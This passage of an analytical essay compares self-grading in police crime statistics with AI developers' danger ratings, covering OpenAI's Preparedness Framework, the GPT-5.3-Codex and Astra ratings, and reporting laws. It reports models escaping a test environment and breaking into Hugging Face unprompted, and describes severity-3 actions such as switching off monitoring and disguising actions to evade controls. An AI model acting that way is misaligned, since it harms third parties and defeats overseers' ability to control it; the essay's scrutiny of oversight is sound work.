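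The true number of aggravated assaults was about 23% higher than the recorded number. The auditors had put the difference at 19%, apparently because they divided the missing cases by the corrected total instead of the recorded one. The department acknowledged the mistake, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD continued to misclassify serious attacks last year, audit finds*. Robert Saltzman, a member of the commission that oversees the department, said an error rate of 20% "does not strike me as doing well".

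### What the direction of the errors can show

In the table, staff recorded about 24% of the aggravated assaults as simple, but only 1.8% of the simple assaults as aggravated. If they had just been careless, they should have misclassified similar shares of each.

Nearly five errors lowered the recorded number of serious assaults for every one that raised it. Carelessness alone would have made the number too high. There were many more simple assaults than aggravated ones, so if staff had put 5% of each type in the wrong category, about 1,740 simple assaults would have been recorded as aggravated and about 630 aggravated assaults as simple.

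The Los Angeles Times had also found few minor crimes recorded as serious ones. KCRW's radio report *LAPD Misclassifying Violent Crimes* took this as a sign that the department was trying to make the city look safer than it was. The direction of the errors alone does not establish that, because a shared misunderstanding of the rules can also produce errors mostly in one direction.

The Inspector General found several such misunderstandings after reviewing 3,856 reports of lesser crimes. Officers gave each report a title from California's penal code, and a records clerk converted the title into a computer code that determined the FBI category. "Felony battery", an attack that causes serious injury, had no code, so clerks were likely to enter plain "battery", which the computer counted as a simple assault. The department also generally treated threatening somebody with a weapon as a minor offence,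 although the FBI's manual classifies it as aggravated assault. Such threats made up 27% of the aggravated assaults the department had missed.

Another fifth were domestic violence cases in which the officer did not specify whether the assault was simple or aggravated. More than three-quarters of domestic violence and child abuse reports from 2008 to 2013 left this out of the title, and whoever entered the report often chose the simple assault code. When the department surveyed its stations, about 70% of the staff interviewed had received little or no training in the FBI's rules.

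The Inspector General estimated that about 9% of the assaults recorded as simple each year were aggravated. Correcting these and a few errors in other categories would have raised the yearly number of aggravated assaults by an average of 36% between 2008 and 2014, or about 30% after allowing for errors in the other direction.

Confusion over definitions explains much of this, but the confusion may have lasted partly because commanders had no incentive to contest figures that were too low. The department also had earlier warnings. A 2012 internal audit, published in the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD records reveal flaws in crime reporting*, had found enough misclassified cases in one month to raise the number of aggravated assaults by about 10%.

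The Inspector General also could not rule out deliberate downgrades, because a small number of wrong categories had no clear explanation. Staff could change a category after the first entry, and in the earlier years they often did so without the form showing who approved the change and why. When the Inspector General could find the reason for a mistaken change, it was usually a misread rule. Comparing the dates of these later changes with the dates of CompStat meetings would be a more direct way to look for manipulation than counting all errors together.

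### Better grading and a worse crime rate

In October 2014 the department set up a Data Integrity Unit, which had trained 943 employees by the following September. From 2015 the shift supervisor, not the records clerk, had to choose the FBI category. In the first quarter of 2015, correcting the remaining errors would have raised recorded aggravated assaults by 18%, half the earlier average.

This made the city look more dangerous. The department was reporting a 27% rise in aggravated assaults for 2015, but the Inspector General projected 13% with the missed cases added to both years. In Gujarat, too, honest audits had lowered the reported compliance of plants that were polluting less.

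The department defended its earlier trends more successfully than its totals. A computer analysis of nearly eight years of records, described in the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD underreported serious assaults, skewing crime stats for 8 years* (2015), found roughly the same number of errors each year, so the yearly declines were still accurate. The Inspector General reached a similar conclusion. However, a steady error rate doesn't establish motive, since steady pressure on commanders could produce that rate as easily as a steady misunderstanding.

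The area's commanding officer, who also has to answer for the area's figures at CompStat meetings, must now approve a form for any change to a crime's category. The Data Integrity Unit reviews these changes, and commanders must explain notable ones at the meetings.

All these estimates rely on what officers wrote in their reports. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *OIG Crime Stats Audit* (2023) found that Chicago police had misclassified only 3.1% of the assault-related incidents in its sample, but it compared the category with the officer's account and did not check whether the account was accurate. This kind of audit can miss a downgraded assault if the officer left a knife out of the report.

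### What retired New York officers described

Former NYPD officers described such methods to Eterno and colleagues. One said officers had put lower values on stolen goods so that a theft would not count as grand larceny, or had recorded the theft as lost property. Another recalled a clear robbery recorded as two lesser crimes, a larceny and an assault. A third said a commanding officer might "suggest" that a burglary was a criminal trespass.

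In March 2012 the researchers emailed an anonymous survey to 4,069 retirees of all ranks who had registered on a police department database. They received 1,962 replies and used 1,770 of them. They asked respondents whether they personally knew of any crime report changed to make the figures look better, and asked them to rate different kinds of pressure from management from 1 to 10.

| Year of retirement | Knew of a changed report | Pressure to reduce index crime | Pressure to downgrade index crime | Pressure to report accurately |
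|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1981–1993 | 30.3% | 4.46 | 3.77 | 5.25 |
| 1994–2001 | 34.5% | 5.45 | 4.16 | 5.75 |
| 2002–2012 | 55.5% | 6.36 | 5.63 | 5.28 |

Almost a third of officers who retired before CompStat began knew of a changed report, so CompStat did not create the practice. In its early years, officers felt more pressure both to reduce crime and to report it accurately, and the small rise in pressure to downgrade was not statistically significant. Pressure to downgrade rose much more among officers who retired from 2002 onwards. By then, pressure to reduce index crime had grown further, while pressure for accuracy had fallen back.

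Part of the rise in the first column may come from the survey's design. The researchers told everyone who had retired since 1994 to consider only their experience from that year on. Someone who left in 1998 was therefore describing at most five years, while someone who left in 2010 was describing about 16 and had more time to learn of a case. This limit cannot explain why the last group also knew of more cases than the first, whose members could draw on their whole careers. But the first group had to remember events from at least 18 years earlier, and publicity about manipulation may have influenced the answers of all three groups.

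The survey counted officers who knew of a changed report, not the number of reports changed, and some officers may have known only secondhand. It therefore cannot show what share of crimes officers downgraded or how much of the city's fall in crime was real. Eterno and colleagues also cite hospital figures, in which emergency visits for assault rose from 25,181 in 1999 to 47,779 in 2006 while the police reported a substantial decline. Changes in how hospitals recorded visits, or in how many victims sought treatment, could explain some of this discrepancy.

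Outsiders could not check the reports. In 2005 the head of a city anti-corruption commission resigned after the department refused to let him see them. Police Commissioner Raymond Kelly did order an outside review in early 2011, after research by Eterno and Silverman and press coverage of secret recordings by Adrian Schoolcraft, an officer who had tried to expose downgrading (Morganteen, 2013). Kelly appointed three former federal prosecutors to the Crime Reporting Review Committee.

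The committee assessed the department's audit system but did not regrade any crimes. Its 2013 report called the audit programme "robust" and "professional", according to DNAinfo's *NYPD audit finds thousands of crimes were downgraded* (2013). It also said "egregious" errors persisted in certain precincts even though supervisors were supposed to review each report. One reading was that supervisors did not review the reports properly, and the worst was that they were "complicit in the downgrading".

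The committee recommended formal outside review of the audits and more accountability for officers and supervisors behind the egregious errors. Kelly praised its work and said the department would adopt the recommendations and stricter audits. Without an independent regrading of New York's reports, though, nobody can compare how many crimes were recorded as too minor with how many were recorded as too serious, as one can for Los Angeles.

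### Crimes missing from the record in England and Wales

A police force can also keep a crime out of its figures by never recording it, or by recording it and later cancelling the record. In 2014 this was a much bigger problem in England and Wales than choosing the wrong category. HMIC's *Crime-recording* (2014), a police inspectorate report on all 43 forces, found that 96% of the crime records reviewed were in the correct category. But it estimated that forces had failed to record 19% of reported crimes, or more than 800,000 a year. The figure was 33% for violent crimes and 26% for sexual offences.

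The inspectors also reviewed 3,246 decisions to cancel a recorded rape, robbery or violent crime and judged 664 of them wrong, including 220 of the 1,077 cancelled rape records. An audit that checked only how recorded crimes were classified would have missed both problems and given the forces an excellent score.

The inspectors again attributed many of the errors to poor work rather than manipulation. They blamed inadequate supervision for about half and ignorance of the rules for 21%. In 34 forces, frontline staff had received no basic training in recording crime.

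There was also some direct evidence of pressure. One force had made reducing crimes such as burglary and robbery a priority. An assistant chief constable there emailed staff that the numbers for these crimes were too high and that officers should investigate a report before deciding whether to record it. In an online survey of officers and staff, about a fifth of respondents who made recording decisions said that in the previous six months they had felt pressure not to record a crime. Respondents chose to take part, so they may not have been typical.

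HMIC had difficulty obtaining firm evidence of dishonesty. It wrote to 20 people who had testified to a parliamentary inquiry and appeared to know of manipulation. Only two replied, and neither supplied proof. But several forces accepted that chasing targets had distorted their records in the past.

Parliament's Public Administration Committee had published its inquiry report, *Caught red-handed* (2014), that April. The crime figures lost their accreditation the same year because of doubts about the quality and consistency of the data, as the Scottish Police Authority's *SPA Freedom of Information response on accredited crime statistics* (2024) explains. They are still official statistics but no longer carry the mark showing that they meet the full national standard. The Office for Statistics Regulation said in its review *The quality of police recorded crime statistics for England and Wales*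 (2024) that the Home Office must strengthen its oversight of police data before the regulator would reassess the figures.

### Ten years of repeated inspections

The inspectorate, now called HMICFRS, has kept checking samples of reports against the forces' records. Its report *How effectively do the police record crime?* (August 2025) compares four rounds of inspections.

| Inspections | All crime recorded | Violent crime recorded | Sexual offences recorded |
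|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 80.5% | 66.9% | 74.2% |
| 2016–20 | 89.7% | 86.8% | 93.6% |
| 2021–22 | 92.9% | 90.0% | 96.2% |
| 2023–25 | 94.8% | 93.6% | 95.9% |

The last row is not fully comparable with the others. In May 2023 the Home Office changed the rules so that when a victim reports, for example, stalking and criminal damage by the same person, the force usually records only the stalking. This left forces with fewer crimes to record, so they could miss fewer. The figures up to 2022 predate the change and show the share of crimes that forces failed to record falling from 19.5% to 7.1%.

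The inspections are one of the few long-run tests of independent re-rating, but they had no comparison group because the inspectorate visited every force. Many forces also improved their training, gave recording to specialist teams and separated those teams from the people responsible for performance. The inspections prompted some of these changes. All nine forces interviewed for the Office for Statistics Regulation's *What we found* said inspections had been instrumental in improving their records. The regulator also says better recording contributed to the rise in recorded crime between 2015 and 2020.

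Some of the gains did not last. Sussex Police recorded 94.6% of crimes in 2016 but 85.6% in the 2021–22 round, and Devon and Cornwall Police's rate fell from 93.4% in 2017 to 84%. Kent Police, praised in the 2014 report for its improvements, recorded only 83.6% in the next round before reaching 96.7%.

HMICFRS also found that 379 (2.3%) of the 16,257 recorded crimes in its 2021–25 samples should not have been recorded. At that rate, the 5.3 million crimes recorded in the year to March 2025 include about 122,000 unnecessary records, while an estimated 285,000 crimes are missing. Together, these errors lower the total by about 163,000.

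Some staff recorded crimes "just in case", and over-recording often happened in forces trying to raise their standards. The inspectors concentrated on missing crimes, so for a force worried about its next grade, leaving a crime out was riskier than recording one too many.

The remaining gaps are largest where an incident can end up outside the crime figures. Inspectors checked incidents that forces had closed as antisocial behaviour against a particular person and found that the forces had recorded only 51.9% of the crimes involved. Half of the missing crimes were harassment. This small, targeted check is weak evidence about crime in general, but it covered a category where a force could leave a crime without making its recorded crime figures worse.

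For 2025–27 the inspectorate has made crime recording part of its broader assessments of how forces investigate crime and protect vulnerable people. If it becomes concerned about a force's records, it will consider a full audit. Standards in Sussex and in Devon and Cornwall fell within about five years of a good result, so inspectors will need to use these assessments to detect such a decline early enough to prompt an audit.

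## Danger levels for new AI models at OpenAI and other developers

Companies that develop advanced AI mostly write their own danger scales, grade their own models on them and decide what each grade obliges them to do, while a police officer who records a stabbing as a minor assault is using categories that somebody else wrote. AI developers are also grading something harder to observe, because a danger level describes what a model could help someone do, or could do by itself, in situations that may never have occurred. They have to infer this from tests, whereas a reviewer can reread a crime report or remeasure the smoke from a chimney.

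OpenAI is the most useful case to follow because several of its decisions in 2026 led to public disputes. Outsiders can read its announcements but not its internal drafts, so they can see where an incentive to rate a model lower could have affected a decision, but they have much less evidence of whether it did.

### How a level becomes a duty

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability that could lead to "severe harm", meaning that thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or that the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. Each has two levels. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and Critical if it could open a new route without precedent.

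| Ability | What High requires | What Critical requires |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Strong security; safeguards against misuse before outside release | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards and security |
| Cybersecurity | The same, plus safeguards against misalignment before large-scale use inside OpenAI | The same halt |
| AI self-improvement | Strong security | The same halt |

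The essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that cybersecurity is the only ability for which a High rating requires safeguards against misalignment. Misalignment here means that the model acts against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving staff or getting around controls.

The first version of the framework also had "low" and "medium" levels. OpenAI dropped them in April 2025 because they played no part in its decisions, so each remaining level brings new duties. The retailer's medium findings had a 90-day deadline, whereas a model just short of High needs none of the safeguards in the table. The step from High to Critical probably burdens the developer most, because a High rating mainly delays a release while a Critical rating stops work on the model itself.

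A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about) "of all severity levels" in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal. Words such as "many", "well-protected" and "new" leave room for judgement, as "material" does in accounting.

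OpenAI can also change what a level requires. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, the framework allows OpenAI to relax its own. To do so, OpenAI must conclude that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce it and stay more protective than the other developer. Changing the requirement is one of the three ways to improve a compliance status without a repair, and it would leave the model's rating the same.

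### Who assesses, advises and decides

Before a release, OpenAI's staff run automated tests. Each test has a preset score that suggests the model may have crossed a threshold. The staff put the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from different parts of the company. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for a deeper study, perhaps with outside experts. The group considers the scores but is not bound by them, because the framework calls for "holistic judgment".

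If the model has reached a level, the group reads a second report on the planned safeguards and advises whether they are good enough. The chief executive, or someone they name, makes all final decisions, including whether to release the model and accept the remaining risk. A board committee can review these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

The chief executive's side also appoints the advisory group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who makes the group's final decisions. The chief executive's side can also decide without the group, and the framework explicitly denies the group the power to "filibuster". Proposed changes to the framework go through the same process, so the executives who gain most from an early release decide the rating, the requirement and the threshold, subject to the board.

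This partly resembles the old arrangement in Gujarat, where a plant chose its auditor. Unlike those auditors, the advisory group doesn't have to win new clients each year, and its members would share the blame for a disaster. Employees may also request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, which makes an inconvenient report harder to hide. Still, the required chain of decisions includes nobody from outside OpenAI. Under the framework, OpenAI can seek outside evaluation and independent expert opinion when it thinks them necessary.

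### The disputed safeguard in February

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026 and treated it as High for cybersecurity, the first of its models to get that level. In the system card, the safety report that accompanies a model, OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached High but applied that level because it could not rule out the possibility.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then complained that the rating required safeguards against misalignment, which OpenAI did not appear to have put in place (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI replied that these safeguards applied only when High cyber ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy. It conceded that the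 framework's wording was "ambiguous". Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, responded that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

The framework's table mostly supports the critics. The words "in conjunction with" appear in the column describing the risks at each level, in a sentence about models that could get past OpenAI's technical controls. The safeguard column requires protection against misalignment for large-scale internal use and sets no condition about autonomy.

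OpenAI's reading has some basis, because the framework elsewhere tells staff to choose safeguards that match the ways a harm could come about, and a model that cannot act alone for long is less likely to cause harm by itself. But an appendix lists "lack of autonomous capability" among the claims OpenAI can use to show that its protection against a misaligned model is sufficient. This suggests that a lack of autonomy is a way to meet the requirement, and that OpenAI has to demonstrate it with evidence in the report on safeguards.

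The burden of proof mattered because the evidence was weak. OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped rankings for completing tasks autonomously. The exemption depended on long-range autonomy, but in the 2025 revision of the framework OpenAI had moved that ability from those it grades to a list of research topics, which have no High or Critical level.

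OpenAI gave the model the more serious rating, then interpreted that rating's requirements narrowly. Anyone checking only for downgrades would have concluded that the company was being cautious.

The dispute mattered legally because California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, described the law as asking companies to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. Such a law gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, which are harder to violate. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied, and the state's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

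OpenAI has also published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* that covers its legal duties, while the Preparedness Framework also includes practices that go beyond the law. A critic now has to establish which document contains a promise before arguing that breaking it was illegal.

### A break-in by models that were not rated Critical

Five months later, the rating itself came into question. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated July 9, treats the new flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and two smaller models as High in both cybersecurity and biology. OpenAI said they fell short of Critical because, in its tests, Sol and the second-largest model could find flaws and produce parts of an attack but could not carry out a whole attack on a well-protected target by themselves.

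Later that month, OpenAI disclosed that Sol and a more capable, unreleased model had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models were taking a cybersecurity test, and OpenAI had reduced their safeguards to see everything they could do. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. California has since sued OpenAI over the incident.

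Several outside experts thought the break-in met OpenAI's definition of Critical, Nolan (2026) reported on July 25 in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already passed its own limits*. Johnston said a "plain reading" suggested that it did. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the break-in did not count, OpenAI needed to explain much better how the threshold worked.

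Johnston also saw how the company could argue against a Critical rating. The first condition for Critical requires exploits of all severity levels, and the flaws used in the break-in may not have included the most serious kind, which give an attacker deep control of an operating system. This argument makes the model's rating depend on the severity ratings of the flaws it finds, which are themselves open to dispute. It does not apply to the second condition, which has no severity requirement. The open questions there would be whether Hugging Face was a hardened target and whether the attack strategy was new. The models certainly had only a broad goal, since nobody had asked for the attack.

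OpenAI did not answer when Fortune asked whether the models had met the Critical standard. It said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and its board committee. Two weeks later it repeated that Sol was rated High. In September it described a different model as the first it had designated Critical, so neither model in the break-in had received that rating.

The break-in is strong evidence that somebody at OpenAI underestimated something, but it does not prove that Sol's rating was wrong. Two models took part, and the unreleased one may have done what Sol could not. The framework treats any single round of testing as a lower limit on what a model can do, because people keep finding better ways to draw out its abilities. An honest, careful team could still have missed an ability in Sol that appeared only when many attempts ran for days.

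OpenAI also had a lot to gain from the lower rating, because a Critical rating on July 9 would have required it to stop developing its flagship model at the moment of release. Outsiders can't distinguish a rating lowered out of self-interest from an honest mistake, because there is only one decision to examine, no second rater and no public record of the committee's discussion.

In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reports that monitoring was not running on the model that escaped because OpenAI had underestimated the model's abilities, according to Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist. OpenAI had concentrated monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, so the low estimate removed the monitoring most likely to reveal the error. It is less clear why the estimate was low, but nobody needed to act in bad faith for it to have this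 effect.

### How OpenAI rated Astra

In the next rating, by contrast, OpenAI announced on August 7 that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of test results and advice from experts. It adds that Astra played no part in the break-in.

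OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on September 1. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers during training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently, and Astra again did far better than Sol. It also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In trials led by experts, it found new weaknesses in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into complete attacks.

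A company that wanted to avoid the rating could have disputed this evidence, because the first condition refers to "many" critical systems and the announcement describes success against one browser, one operating system and a component of a browser. OpenAI could have waited for results on a power grid or a bank, but it chose the more serious level. This counts against the theory that developers always exploit unclear wording to rate their models lower.

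Under OpenAI's framework, a Critical rating requires the company to halt development until it has specified adequate standards. In August, OpenAI paused the Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security controls and let other work continue. At that point it had said only that it could not rule out Critical, so it could argue that the full halt did not yet apply. When it confirmed the rating 25 days later, it also announced that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release, so it never had to halt all development of a model it had formally rated Critical.

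This sequence is defensible, because a halt is meant to prevent dangerous work without protection, and OpenAI says it stopped the work that lacked protection. It also described the safeguards it now required. But Astra reached Critical, the highest level, before OpenAI had published the revised rules for it. The April 2025 framework said that OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached that level. The company promised a revision on August 18, yet its September announcement still links to the April 2025 version. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, describes a framework for codifying the new training practices as work in progress.

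Once OpenAI had accepted the rating, release depended on whether it judged that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The company published some figures to support that judgement. In one set of requests meant to trick the models into forbidden cyber work, Astra refused 91.5% and Sol refused 59%. In a simulation based on the break-in, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of tests when it ran without its production safeguards, and Astra never did.

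These are large improvements, but the framework sets no passing threshold for either figure. The remaining 8.5% of requests might be acceptable if other layers of protection would catch them, but not if a determined attacker can keep trying. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had criticised the 2025 version for the same omission, arguing that its sections on safeguards generally do not specify how much assurance the safeguards need to provide. A higher rating therefore limits a developer's discretion less than it appears to, because the developer still decides when it has done enough.

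### What the higher rating cost

Part of OpenAI's slowdown followed from the break-in, although some news reports presented it as a consequence of Astra's rating. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and the September announcement make it possible to separate the two causes. In the table below, reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for good results.

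| Measure | Main reason |
|---|---|
| Two-week pause in some training of the newest models | The break-in |
| Largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until August 28 | Both |
| Monitoring of all reinforcement learning and tests that use tools, for models at Sol's level or above | Both |
| Monitoring of every other use of Astra with tools | Astra's possible Critical level |
| Pause in Astra work without the stricter security controls | Astra's possible Critical level |
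| Limited access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities | Astra's confirmed Critical level |

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. Restricting access also affects sales. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI sees cyber defence tools as a critical source of revenue, yet only a handful of partners would get Astra's full abilities at first. OpenAI also warned that the safeguards might interrupt ordinary customers' legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

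These burdens make Astra the best evidence in OpenAI's record that a developer will accept a more serious rating when a less serious one is arguable. The evidence is limited, however, because in August OpenAI was under scrutiny for the break-in, and experts had just accused it of ignoring its own definition. If it had rated a still more capable model High and that model had then attacked someone, the damage to its reputation and legal position would have been much worse. In terms of the first section's model, the chance of detection and the penalty had both risen sharply.

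A severe rating can also help sales. A company that calls its model the first to reach Critical is telling buyers of security software that the model is better than anything else it sells. Police commanders and factory owners get no such benefit from a bad grade. This may be one reason developers sometimes rate upwards, so upward ratings alone do not show that safety staff have prevailed over commercial staff.

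The burden a rating imposes also depends on how the company interprets its duties. In February, OpenAI's narrow reading made a High rating less burdensome, and in August the provisional wording avoided a complete halt. A company can more easily be cautious about a rating when it can be flexible about the consequences. No statement or document shows that OpenAI reasoned this way, but anyone judging a developer's restraint should consider both the rating and the duties that follow from it.

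The statistical methods from other fields are of little use here. Accounting researchers could look for bunching among thousands of companies, and the inspectors in England and Wales sampled thousands of crimes. OpenAI makes a few decisions a year about a model's danger level, with different tests each time. Outsiders would learn more from a second opinion on the same model, by someone with the same access, than from any pattern across a dozen models.

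### The disputed change to the preparedness team

The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. The team had assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. Its responsibilities reportedly went to senior staff in existing teams, with separate people in charge of biological and cyber risks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed the report without first asking OpenAI for comment, then added the company's denial.

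"We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson said. OpenAI said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. In both accounts, different people lead the work on different risks, but the accounts differ on whether those people still form a team.

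Who those leaders report to matters most for ratings. A cyber specialist inside a product group would depend on colleagues who want to ship the product. A specialist who reports to the head of safety would be somewhat better protected, though both ultimately work for the same chief executive. OpenAI's description suggests that the leaders report to the head of safety. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group gives the formal advice, not the preparedness team, so the change may not have affected who decides.

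About a week after the reported reorganisation, OpenAI announced that Astra might be Critical, which also counts somewhat against the view that the change was a plan to get lower ratings. The tests were probably under way or planned by then, so the announcement doesn't show how the new arrangement will perform when nobody is watching closely.

### Levels at Anthropic and Google

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, took a similar step more than a year before Astra. Its Responsible Scaling Policy tied sets of protections, called AI Safety Levels, to thresholds of ability. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied the third level, which added security against theft of the model and safeguards against its misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model had reached the threshold for that level, but said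 it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for earlier models. It called the step precautionary and provisional.

No break-in explains this decision, so it is in some ways better evidence of voluntary caution than Astra's rating. However, earlier that month Anthropic had narrowed the third level's security standard to exclude some attacks by employees with access to the systems that handle the model. The company may have sincerely judged the old standard unrealistic, but the change still made the more serious level easier to satisfy shortly before Anthropic applied it.

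A larger change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind its models, arguing that stopping alone would achieve little if competitors carried on. This weakened the protection that a high rating offered, but it also removed a reason to avoid one. Anthropic's staff may find it easier to report a dangerous ability if the report cannot stop the company's work, much as companies may have become more willing to report small losses after the New York Stock Exchange relaxed its listing rules. More candid ratings after February would not necessarily mean that the models are safer.

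Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines Critical Capability Levels, and the company tests models against alert thresholds that a model should cross before it reaches a level. In 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed the alert threshold for one cybersecurity level but had not reached the level itself. Google responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards.

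An alert of this kind leads to more testing and preparation instead of a halt, so staff who are unsure about a model can declare one without stopping their colleagues' work. The developer must still decide later whether to halt, and could leave a model in the alert zone for too long. OpenAI's "cannot rule out" served a similar purpose for Astra, although the company's framework has no separate level for it.

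The companies also differ about which dangers to grade. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework, saying publicly that the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm and that other policies would cover it. Five months later Google added a level for harmful manipulation to its own framework. Removing a category avoids a bad rating more completely than lowering the rating does, because the model then gets no rating for that danger. Narrowing a framework to the gravest risks is defensible, but developers' ratings cannot be compared on a danger that only one of them grades.

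### Severity grades for what a model does

OpenAI grades what its models could do, and it also gives numbered severity grades to things they have done in tests. The grades in the GPT-5.6 system card come partly from deployment simulation. In this method, researchers take a sample of real conversations with an earlier model and have the new model respond instead, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. This shows how the new model might behave in ordinary use, without questions written to trap it.

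According to the card, as quoted by the security company NeuralTrust, severity 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user "would likely not anticipate and strongly object to". Examples include deleting data from cloud storage without approval, switching off monitoring and disguising actions to get past security controls. When OpenAI simulated Sol doing internal coding work, it found more severity-3 actions than with the previous model, GPT-5.5, but said that the absolute rates remained low.

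A low rate can still produce many incidents. In an invented example, a model that took such an action in one of every 100,000 tasks would do so about 100 times in ten million tasks. The harm would also depend on what the model did, since deleting a test file matters less than disabling an alarm.

OpenAI runs the simulation and publishes the grades, so it is again rating its own product. It has less incentive to downgrade findings here than with High and Critical, because the Preparedness Framework doesn't require a halt or set a deadline at any particular number of severity-3 actions. OpenAI deserves credit for putting the unfavourable comparison with GPT-5.5 among the most important findings on the card's opening pages, but it is easier for a company to be frank about a number that doesn't delay a release.

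If a later rule blocked the release of any model with too many severity-3 actions, there would be pressure to grade borderline actions just below 3. That line depends on whether a user would "strongly" object or merely object, which is open to argument. Deleting old files while tidying a folder, for example, could be graded either way.

Even so, these grades would be easier to check than a danger level. A simulation records the request, the model's steps and the result, so two people could grade the same record separately, without knowing which model produced it or what the first grade was. To check a danger level, a second rater would need access to the unreleased model, and enough time and skill to find abilities that the developer's tests had missed.

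## Which AI incidents must be reported

A developer that grades its models' behavior must also decide which incidents are serious enough to report to a government. The legal definition of a reportable incident sets another threshold, which the developer is the first to apply. If the developer wrongly decides that an incident falls below it, the regulator may never learn that there was a decision to check.

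### Four kinds of incident

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most powerful models to report every "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. The law recognises four kinds:

- Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without permission, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm. Such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
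- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to produce such behaviour, and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report goes to the state, not to the public, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. A large developer that fails to report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

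New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident identically, according to Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026). New York requires a report within 72 hours and sets a maximum penalty of $3 million for repeat violations.

The first three kinds require actual harm, and Arnold and Llerena object that governments would want the information before anyone is hurt. Only the fourth can serve as a warning, but it combines several conditions, and a developer that successfully disputes any one of them does not have to report the incident. If a lawyer thinks an incident has a 70% chance of meeting each of three conditions, and the chances are independent, the chance that it meets all three is only 34%.

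The European Union's rules cover more kinds of harm. OpenAI has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which gives a developer five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The deadline is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and ten days for a death. These reports also go to the authorities, not the public.

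The European deadlines start when the developer becomes aware of an incident, and California's start at discovery. A developer with poor monitoring therefore gets more time to report, and the report of an incident that nobody notices is never overdue. The retailer's scanner, by contrast, checks for flaws on a fixed schedule, whether or not the responsible team wants it to.

### Decisions before a report

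Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, staff follow an internal response plan to decide whether an event counts as an "AI safety incident" and how severe it is. They also investigate the event and analyse whether any law requires a report. If they decide one does, they gather the information for the authorities.

OpenAI needs a procedure like this to separate software faults from dangerous models. But it makes all of these decisions itself, and an early "no" can end the review before anyone checks the event against the law. The framework's section on incidents doesn't include the response plan's severity grades or definitions, so outsiders cannot tell which events would be excluded at the first step.

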